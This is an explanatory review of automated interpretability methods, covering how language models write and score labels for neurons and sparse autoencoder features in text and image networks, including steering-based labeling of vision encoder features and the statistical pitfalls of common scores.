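# Language model explanations of features in models of images, games, biology and sound

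## How a language model labels a feature and how the label is scored

In automated feature labeling, a language model describes what a part of another neural network responds to. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It has layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output, such as the name of an object in a photograph, a move in a chess position, or the next word of a text. The numbers in between come without labels, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to work out after training which patterns of activity go with, for example, dogs' ears or a pinned bishop.

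Researchers used to label neurons by hand, looking at the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and guessing what those inputs had in common. This is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model, and then test the descriptions. They built the procedure for text, and other groups have since adapted it to networks that process images, games, proteins and sound.

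A description of this kind, or label, is a hypothesis about the network. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist on this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They also insist on separating several claims that people might infer from a plausible label: that the part of the network in question follows a consistent pattern, that the label states that pattern correctly, and that the network uses the part in the way the label suggests. Showing that one of these is true does not show that the others are. For example, a part may respond very consistently to something that nobody can name, and the output may hardly depend on a part even when its label is perfectly correct.

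### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron is often a poor choice to label because it can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. No short label can describe such a neuron correctly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network, Inception v1, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

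The leading explanation is superposition. A network may benefit from representing many more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each property with a mixture of neurons instead of a single neuron. The mixtures overlap, so one neuron takes part in many of them. The overlap causes little interference as long as each property is rare and few occur together.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network whose single neuron is either on or off. The network must predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in four equally common types of text, each with its own correct continuation. If the neuron fires only for type A, the network gets type A right and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over the other three continuations. Its average loss, the measure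 of error that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two types, even though nothing here forces the network to fit many properties into little space.

Researchers look for better units than neurons. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons. Its activity on one input is a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a mixture of the neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a direction, or in the simplest case a single neuron, whose strength researchers can measure on any input. That strength, on a whole input or on one part of it such as a token, is the feature's activation.

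A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that finds candidate features. It learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of neuron activities on one input, and the vector **b** is an offset that is the same for all inputs. Each **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is that feature's activation on this input, which is zero or positive. The sum runs over all the features. Training adjusts the directions, the offset and the rule that computes the activations to reduce both the squared difference between the two sides of the equation and the total of the activations. Reducing the total activation pushes nearly all the activations to zero on any one input, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Bricken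 and colleagues used this method to split the activity of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features.

The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activity compactly, so it is an empirical finding that its features often look meaningful. The reconstruction also loses some information. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing the activity in one layer of a small language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

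### Explaining and simulating

The procedure of Bills and colleagues works on both neurons and SAE features. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the procedure collects examples and writes a label, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the scoring in detail. The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers run a large body of text through the network and record the activation on every token. For GPT-2 XL this meant 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each.
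2. They pick the excerpts with the highest activations, the top-activating examples, and give five of them to a language model, the explainer. In the original format the explainer receives a long list with one token per line and its activation next to it. It answers with a short label.
3. A second language model, the simulator, receives the label and some held-out examples, which are excerpts that played no part in writing the label. It does not receive the activations. It predicts them, token by token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
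4. The researchers compare the predictions with the true activations. The agreement is the simulation score.

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The test has *n* tokens. For token *i*, *a*ᵢ is the true activation and *c*ᵢ is the simulator's prediction. The averages of the true and predicted values are μₐ and μ꜀, and their standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread around the average, are σₐ and σ꜀. A product in the sum is positive when both values are above their averages or both are below. The score is 1 when the predictions have a perfect linear relation to the true activations and rise with them, about 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when the predictions tend to fall as the true activations rise.

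Cunningham and colleagues give labels and scores for the first five features of one of their autoencoders, without selecting among them. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the simulator would have done better with no label.

In its announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly by this measure, though more than 1,000 had labels scoring 0.8 or more. The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which the OpenAI team searched one layer for directions that were easy to label, instead of labeling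 its existing neurons. The average score in that layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that SAE features scored higher than neurons and other ready-made directions, though the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer of their model.

A label's score can also depend on the language models used to write and test it. Lee and colleagues changed only the format in which the explainer received its examples, replacing the long list of pairs with the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, and the new prompt was less than half as long. With GPT-4, the format made no clear difference. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise a similar concern that a high score may partly reflect the skill of the simulator, itself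 an opaque model, at guessing patterns. A weak simulator can also give a good label a low score.

A label's score also depends on the choice of test excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts (640 tokens in total), five with high activations and five drawn at random. They included the high-activation excerpts because most features are active so rarely that ten random excerpts would usually contain no strong activation, and the score would then measure very little. The scores were much lower when they used only random excerpts, as Bills and colleagues had also done.

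### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a model to predict the feature's activation at every token, which takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so whether a label predicts that the feature is active matters more than whether it predicts how strongly. The paper therefore treats a label as a classifier that sorts inputs into those that activate the feature and those that do not.

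In the detection test, a language model receives the label and a few short texts and predicts which of them activate the feature. The detection score is the accuracy of its predictions. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the test, described an early version in July 2024. For each feature, the group used fifty activating texts, five from each tenth of the range between weak and strong activations, and twenty random texts on which the feature was inactive. The model received five texts at a time. Later experiments used 100 activating and 100 inactive texts.

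Fuzzing applies the same test to single tokens. Every text activates the feature and has some tokens marked. In some texts the marked tokens are those on which the feature is active, and in others they are picked at random. The judge decides which texts are marked correctly. A label that names the right word but omits the context it needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two scores together give more information than either alone. In EleutherAI's first trials, however, the judge almost never rejected the wrongly marked texts.

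Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 texts each and the open-weight model Llama 70B as judge, would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in a form that many commercial models do not support and $18,700 in the form that works with any model. Detection and fuzzing also agree with human ratings about as well as simulation does. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

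The yes-or-no tests also showed that labels the explainer wrote from top-activating examples alone were specific but failed on weaker activations. Labels from a random sample of all activating texts covered more of the range but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Researchers who write a label from the strongest examples and test it only on other strong examples will not notice that it is too narrow.

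### Precision, recall and a worked example

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases fitting the label in which the feature is active. The broad label has perfect precision but poor recall. The narrow label has perfect recall, since the feature is active every time "stop" follows "don't", but lower precision because it misses the activations after "won't".

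These definitions treat the feature as a detector of whatever the label describes. Much of the literature treats the label as a predictor of the feature, which swaps precision and recall. EleutherAI does this, as does *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). That paper tested 300 labels of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and found that they were often wrong. By the definitions above, their average recall was 64% and their average precision was 50%.

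A bad label can get a high score because of how researchers pick test examples. Suppose a chess network has a feature that is active in 20 of 1,000 positions, and a king is in check (under attack) in all 20. In total, a king is in check in 100 of the 1,000 positions. The explainer sees some of the 20 and writes the label "king in check".

| | King in check | No check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 20 | 0 | 20 |
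| Feature inactive | 80 | 900 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All 20 activations are on checks, so precision is 100%. The feature is active on only 20 of the 100 checks, so recall is 20% and the label describes the feature badly. The real pattern must be narrower, perhaps check by a knight.

A detection test scores the label on the 20 active positions and 20 inactive ones drawn at random. If the judge never misreads a board, it calls every check active and so gets all 20 active positions right. Of the 980 inactive positions, 80 are checks, so a random draw of 20 contains on average 20 × 80/980 ≈ 1.6 of them. The judge gets those wrong and the other 18.4 right, for an expected accuracy of (20 + 18.4)/40, or about 96%.

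Over all 1,000 positions the correlation gives a different picture. Let *a* be 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere, and let *c* be 1 where there is a check and 0 elsewhere. The averages are 0.02 and 0.10. Both values are 1 in 20 positions out of 1,000, so the average of their product is 0.02. The standard deviations are √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 and √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30. Then

$$r = \frac{0.02 - 0.02 \times 0.10}{0.14 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.018}{0.042} \approx 0.43$$

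The label scores well on the test because of how the positions are sampled, not because accuracy is more lenient than correlation. The same correlation formula gives about 0.92 with the expected counts from the 40 test positions. Inactive positions outnumber active ones by 49 to 1, but the test draws equal numbers of both, so it includes on average only one or two of the 80 checks on which the label fails. In about 18% of such tests, none of these checks appears and the label scores 100%, as the correct label would.

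Accuracy over all 1,000 positions does not solve this problem. The label "king in check" would be right for 920 of them (92%), but a label that fits no position would be right for 980, because the feature is nearly always inactive.

A better remedy is to include hard negatives, which are inputs that fit the label, or nearly fit it, but leave the feature inactive. If the 20 inactive positions in the test are all checks, the judge calls all 40 positions active, and its accuracy drops from 96% to 50%, no better than chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label by how it was tested. Selected activating examples are weak support, and correct predictions on unseen active and inactive inputs are moderate support. Stronger support requires hard negatives and a demonstration that the label does not fit similar features equally well. Finding hard negatives takes some ingenuity. EleutherAI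 tried taking them from texts that activate features with similar directions.

Huang and colleagues make the same argument about text. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "year 2000 and 2001". A test with five top-activating and five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", because any given year is rare in a large body of text, so the label can get a perfect score.

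*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scores themselves. It starts from the correct labeling of a set of inputs and damages it in two ways. The first test removes the label from half of the inputs that fit it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 scores passed, including correlation over all inputs. Plain accuracy failed both tests. Correlation on a mix of top and random examples failed the second, as did balanced accuracy, which weights active and inactive inputs equally, much as the 20-and-20 chess test does. The scores failed mostly because the features were rarely active. Nearly every score worked for features active on more than a tenth of the inputs, but SAE features are active far less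 often than that.

Computing the correlation over all inputs requires deciding for each one whether the label holds, which soon becomes too expensive when the judge is a large language model. A cheaper test is to have a model generate new inputs that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. This would quickly expose "king in check" as too broad. But as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the test misses labels that are too narrow, because the generated inputs all fit the label and so cannot reveal activations that the label leaves out.

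### Whether the network uses the feature

Precision and recall measure how well a label matches a feature's activations, but they don't measure what those activations do later in the network. To learn that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from the network's activity along a feature and observing the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell the most, which fits the feature's label well.

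A label that describes when a feature activates may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as converting miles to kilometers. They took the neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, replaced their activations with those from a different input, and checked whether the output changed to match. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than neurons picked at random. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. A label written from activating examples would miss this effect.

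Successful steering is not conclusive either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. The result gave a false picture of how the model normally reached its answer.

### What changes when the input is not text

When the network under study is a language model, the explainer can read the same kind of input as the network, so researchers can paste the tokens into a prompt and write the activations next to them. For a photograph, they need an explainer that accepts images and a way to mark the region where the feature is active. For other inputs, they have to choose a translation. A chess position can become a diagram or a line of notation, a protein can become a string of letters with or without biological annotations, and a recording can become a picture of its frequencies or a written description. If the translation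 drops a property, the explainer can include it in the label only by a lucky guess. Lee and colleagues found that changing the layout of plain English text was enough to shift a weaker explainer's scores, so changing the medium probably has a larger effect.

An activation belongs to a token in a text model, but in an image model it may belong to the whole image, a patch or a pixel. A label such as "dog" can be true of the whole image but false of the patch where the feature is active.

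Researchers also cannot assume that the explainer knows the field. Language models have gaps even in text. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build their test sentences and found that most of its mistakes concerned spelling, because the model receives tokens and not letters. For those labels, they used a small program that could check the spelling exactly. The gaps may be wider in chess or biology, and they distort the score as well as the label. If the judge in the earlier chess test notices only half of all checks, it gets 10 of the 20 active positions right and about 19 of the 20 inactive ones. The detection score then falls from 96% to 73%, even though the label and the feature have not changed.

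In 2023, OpenAI listed among the limits of its method that a neuron could represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no words for. An explainer asked to label such a neuron will still produce a label, often a vague one. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels they examined, and suggested that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Low simulation and detection scores do not distinguish a feature with no pattern from one whose pattern has no name. An intruder test can help to tell these cases apart, provided that the judge can perceive the pattern. In this test, the judge sees a set of examples without a label and must find the one that does not activate the feature.

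## Naming image features from their strongest images and from a blank one

Researchers automatically labeled neurons in image networks before they did so in language models. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, used photographs in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, the objects, parts and materials shown. For each neuron, it compared the regions of strong activation with the marked regions and chose the concept that overlapped best. The method could find only concepts that someone had already marked. For example, it had no correct label for a neuron that responded to splashes of water.

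Two methods from 2022 got around this limit. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes free descriptions. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, masks everything except the regions of strong activation, and has a captioning network describe what the regions have in common. The captioning network learned from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons in seven networks. MILAN does not simply output the likeliest caption. It looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

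$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where *E* is the set of image regions, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron at all. The second term, with a weight λ of 0.2, counts against captions so vague that they fit almost everything.

MILAN still made mistakes. It labeled one neuron "athletes" although the neuron's active regions covered the spectators near the athletes, and people had described it as "the crowd". But some of its labels identified neurons that a network relied on. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random class names written there. They used MILAN's labels to find 300 neurons that respond to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy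 on the misleading photographs from 58.8% to 63.7%.

The other method needs no human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and a caption match. CLIP-Dissect uses these lists to rate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection. It then gives a neuron the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations. In the final layer of a classifier, the correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. When the candidate labels were the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one for 95% of these neurons. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the labels a good match. The method averages a neuron's activation over the whole picture, so it ignores where in the picture the neuron is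 active. Also, a single word is not enough to describe some neurons.

Neither method used a general-purpose language model, but their successors do. In Describe-and-Dissect, a captioning model describes the active parts of the strongest images, a language model condenses the captions into labels, and an image generator draws pictures of those labels. MAIA gives a language model tools for running its own experiments. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures guides the next proposal. In one case the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", whose pictures activated the neuron more strongly. Researchers also moved from neurons to SAE features, for instance in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach,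 Karthik and colleagues).

### Five photographs or a white image

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images. Its vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model takes as input along with the text prompt. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use the language model as the explainer that labels the encoder's features. It can do this because it already takes the encoder's output as input.

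Ferrando and colleagues studied the encoders of two such models, Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Google kept Gemma 3's encoder fixed while training the language model to use its output, whereas InternVL3's developers trained the two parts together. Ferrando and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features on activity from the middle of each encoder, using the 1.28 million photographs in the standard ImageNet collection. Each SAE allows 25 features to be active on a patch. For Gemma 3, they also trained an SAE on a layer three quarters of the way through the encoder.

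They compared three ways of getting a label:

1. **Top five images.** They rank photographs by the feature's activation, averaged over all patches, and show the explainer the top five. They mark the active patches in one of two ways. With masks, they cover every patch on which the feature is inactive. With heatmaps, they leave the whole photograph visible and lay a green tint over the active patches. The prompt asks for one sentence describing the highlighted element.
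2. **Steering.** They give the encoder a plain white image and add the feature's direction to its activity at every patch. The prompt again asks what element the image highlights.
3. **The hybrid.** They show the top five images and steer along the feature at the same time.

The intervention in the second and third methods is

$$\mathbf{h}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_j + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **h**ⱼ is the encoder's activity at patch *j*, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and α is the strength. A black image or random noise worked about as well as a white one. A steered label is cheap, because the explainer reads one image instead of five and nobody has to search a collection for the strongest photographs.

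In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) steered a different vision-language model and found that strong interventions on several features at once often corrupted its answers, which became abnormally long. They recommend steering only one or two features, at moderate strength. Ferrando and colleagues steer one feature at a time and chose the steering strength α on a validation set of 500 features.

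The top five images are evidence of what activates a feature. Steering is evidence of how the feature's direction affects the language model's answer, which may not match what activates the feature. Steering also makes the feature active everywhere on an empty background, whereas in an ordinary photograph it may be active on only some of the patches, alongside up to 24 others on each. A steered label is therefore a causal result about the language model's answer under artificial conditions, but it does not establish how the model uses the feature on real photographs. Labels from the top five images scored better on most measures when they more closely resembled the steered label for the same feature.

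### Four scores

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that meaning-based scores must be adapted for images. Ferrando and colleagues use four such scores, all of which test the ordinary encoder, without steering, on photographs that were not used to write the labels.

Mask overlap compares the patches of a photograph where the feature is active with the region a segmentation model outlines when given the feature's label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both regions divided by the number in at least one. This test is similar to predicting the feature's activation on each patch, but coarser.

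Suppose a feature for branches is active on 40 patches of a photograph of a bird in a tree. Given the label "branches", the segmentation model outlines 50 patches, 30 of which are among the 40. The score is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. If the feature counts as the detector, as in the earlier chess example, its precision is 30/40, the share of its active patches that fit the label. Its recall is 30/50, the share of patches fitting the label on which it is active. Given the label "bird", the model outlines 40 patches, only 5 of which are active, and the score falls to 5/75, or about 0.07. The published score is an average over the five test photographs that activate the feature most, so it does not show whether the label also fits photographs on which the feature is inactive.

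CLIP similarity also uses the five strongest test photographs. CLIP turns the label and the active region of each photograph into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the label's vector and the region's. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

The remaining two scores use pictures that an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produces from the label. *CoSy* (2024) developed this approach for neurons. The synthetic activation score is the feature's average activation on those pictures. It has no fixed scale, so comparisons make sense only within one layer of one encoder. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

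### Results

The table gives the averages that Ferrando and colleagues report for the middle layers.

| Encoder and method | Mask overlap | CLIP similarity | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, top five, masks | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.723 |
| Gemma 3, top five, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid, masks | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.788 |
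| Gemma 3, hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3, steering | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.655 |
| InternVL3, top five, masks | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.768 |
| InternVL3, top five, heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.775 |
| InternVL3, hybrid, masks | 0.228 | 0.199 | 0.254 | 0.823 |
| InternVL3, hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.833 |

Steering alone does about as well as the top five images on mask overlap and worse on AUROC. The hybrid clearly leads on both scores that use generated pictures. It does not always have the highest mask overlap, although the paper describes it as the best method on every score. With heatmaps, the hybrid has lower mask overlap than steering alone in both encoders. In Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone has the highest overlap, 0.204 against 0.196 for the hybrid with masks.

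The experiment needs a baseline because a fluent explainer could produce plausible sentences whatever the feature. On 1,000 Gemma 3 features, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering with random directions of the same length, and again with the directions of other features. They scored the resulting labels against the original features. Synthetic activation dropped from 0.353 to 0.008 in both cases, and AUROC from 0.69 to about 0.44. The steered labels therefore depend on the particular feature.

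In the same control, labels from random directions scored 0.149 on mask overlap, compared with 0.204 for steering, 0.206 for the top five images with masks and 0.209 for the hybrid on the same features. All three methods beat the control by a fair margin but hardly differ from each other. On CLIP similarity, even the margin over the control is small, with 0.179 for random directions and 0.186 for the correct ones. A difference of a few thousandths in CLIP similarity is therefore weak evidence for preferring one method to another.

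Larger explainers wrote better steered labels. Ferrando and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Synthetic activation and AUROC rose with each increase in size, and the other two scores tended to rise too. But when given the white image without steering, the largest model described a stylized bird in flight, while the two smaller models described a blank white space. The prompt implies that the image highlights something, which may have encouraged an invented answer.

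### Contextual bias

In one example from the paper, the explainer saw the top five images for a feature and wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The steered label was "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the hybrid label was "Flowering tree branch." Ferrando and colleagues call the error in the first label contextual bias. The feature responds to branches, not birds, but birds sit on branches and ImageNet contains many photographs of animals. If most of the strongest photographs have a bird in them, "bird" is a reasonable guess. MILAN made the same kind of error when it wrote "athletes" for a crowd.

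To measure the problem, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest difference in mask overlap between steering and the top-five method. They had Gemma 3 27B sort the labels into "background", "animal" and "other", and counted how often a background label turned into an animal label under each method. These are their counts, with percentages recalculated from 300:

| Encoder and display | Top five images | Hybrid | Steering |
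|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) | 0 |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) | 0 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) | 0 |

For Gemma 3 with heatmaps, the paper gives 125 features as 47.7% in both the table and the text, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%. The InternVL3 row has the same count with the correct percentage. The 47.7% is most likely a one-digit error, although a true count of 143 would also produce it. The hybrid, which adds steering to the heatmaps, appears to cut the share of animal labels by about 9 percentage points if we use the printed percentages, but by only 3 points (9 features out of 300) if we use the counts.

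These percentages are not general error rates, because the 300 features are not a random sample. They are the features on which the two methods disagreed most about where the labeled thing is, and in the paper's examples steering had the better overlap. Choosing features this way will select many whose top-five label names the wrong part of the photograph. Gemma 3's middle-layer SAE has 7,690 features that are ever active. If the steered labels are right, the 125 errors are 42% of the 300 selected features but only 1.6% of the 7,690. The 1.6% is a minimum, because the other 7,390 features could contain more errors of the same kind.

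Steering's zero does not measure its accuracy either, because the count includes only features that steering labeled as background and records an error when a method labels one as an animal. Steering cannot give a feature both labels, so it would score zero on any such set of features. It has a second advantage if the selection favors features on which steering had a high overlap. If the researchers had started from features that the top-five method labeled as animals and counted how often steering changed them to backgrounds, the top-five method would have scored zero. A fair comparison would take features at random, have people decide what the active patches show, and count every method's errors in both directions.

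There are better reasons to think that steering reduces this bias. A white image has no bird for the explainer to mistake for the feature. The difference between masks and heatmaps also fits the proposed mechanism. Masks hide most of the bird, and using them instead of heatmaps reduces the number of animal labels from 125 to 23 in Gemma 3 and from 125 to 19 in InternVL3. If the researchers chose the 300 features by their overlap under heatmaps, that choice explains part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Masking the inactive patches is a simple remedy that needs no steering, and on these features it removed far more animal labels than adding steering to the heatmaps did.

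Even so, a white image does not entirely remove the influence of context. The language model has learned from captions in which birds and branches appear together, so a direction for branches might add "bird" to its answer even without a photograph. In the example above, the steered label mentions berries, while the two labels written with photographs in view mention blossoms or flowers. The berries may come from the feature or from the words the explainer tends to use.

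### How the explainer and the generated pictures affect the scores

All four scores pass the label through another model that connects words with images. The segmentation model has to outline what the label describes, CLIP has to encode the label's text, and the image generator has to draw what it describes. Labels made of common nouns suit all three models. Steering often produced labels for simpler visual properties, which are harder to test. For example, one feature got the label "Blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth and indistinctness." This may well be correct, but it is unclear which patches a segmentation model should outline for "a sense of depth".

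Ferrando and colleagues also picked the best of the three labels for each Gemma 3 feature and discarded features whose best label had a mask overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features remained. The discarded third may include features with good labels that the scoring models could not score correctly.

Generated pictures have a more specific weakness: they reproduce the context around an object. If a branch feature is wrongly labelled "a bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", an image generator given that label will draw the branch too. The feature then activates, so the wrong label gets a high synthetic activation and a high AUROC. Mask overlap is the score most likely to reveal the mistake. The results for the top five images in Gemma 3 fit this pattern. Replacing masks with heatmaps lowered the overlap from 0.211 to 0.198 but raised AUROC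 from 0.723 to 0.791, even though heatmaps produced over five times as many animal labels among the 300 features. AUROC may also have risen because an explainer that can see the whole photograph names many other features more accurately.

Some features might respond to the artificial look of generated pictures, which would inflate AUROC for any label. The random-direction controls suggest that this is not a general problem, because their labels were also tested with generated pictures and scored slightly below chance.

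Another difficulty is that testing labels on generated pictures favors methods like LINE, which search for labels whose generated pictures activate a neuron strongly. On two networks trained to recognize places, Zaigrajew and colleagues report average AUROC values of 0.93 and 0.94 for LINE, against 0.85 and 0.84 for Describe-and-Dissect. They also measured how well each neuron's activations on images correlated with the images' similarity to the label, as measured by SigLIP, a model like CLIP. Describe-and-Dissect did better on this test for both networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues also note that AUROC often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish a good label from a better one.

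Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, test labels on real photographs, without generated test pictures or segmentation. They argue that mask overlap and CLIP similarity are unsuitable for judging labels that make fine distinctions, such as those between bird species, because the scoring models do not recognize the species reliably. In their test, GPT-5.6-Terra receives a description of a feature and two photographs, and must pick the one that activates the feature more, so chance accuracy is 50%. The encoder represents the two photographs similarly overall, but they activate the feature very differently.

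GPT-5.6-Terra wrote labels from the top-activating images. Using only those labels, it was right 71 to 74% of the time on ImageNet and 59 to 63% of the time on collections of birds and cars. When it saw the images instead of the labels, its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on ImageNet but by about 1 to 6 points on birds and cars. Putting the images into words therefore loses some information, and loses more when the differences are subtle. These labels did not come from steering, so the result does not measure how much information a steered label loses.

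Gu and colleagues also object that steering with a language model relies on that model's alignment between images and words. They instead turn the steered activity back into a picture, so a person or a model can compare the original photograph with versions in which the feature is weaker or stronger. This can separate properties that always occur in the same place, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Adding these pictures to the top-activating images improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. Adding ordinary photographs on which the feature was weak improved it in all eight, by about 2 to 7 points. Such photographs might also reduce contextual bias. For example, a photograph of a bird on bare sand that leaves the branch feature inactive would give the explainer a reason to reject the label "bird".

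## Predicting where in a picture a feature is active from its label

Most of the scores in the previous section ignore where in a picture a feature is active. Mask overlap takes this into account, but only on the photographs that activate the feature most strongly. Simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting the feature's activity at each place in a picture, and some of the test pictures are random.

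The first simulations for image networks made one prediction for each whole picture. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had SigLIP estimate the probability that a picture contained what the label described, and correlated this with the neuron's average activation across the picture. They also showed that the pictures that activate a neuron most are not enough to explain it. When they switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, one at a time, the 15 images (out of 50,000) that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its effect on the classifier's performance, and the top tenth accounted for 31%.

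Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, predicted a neuron's activation for each patch of a picture instead of for the whole picture. A segmentation model outlines the region that fits the label, and the prediction is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. This simulator takes the picture itself as input, but it cannot predict weak activation.

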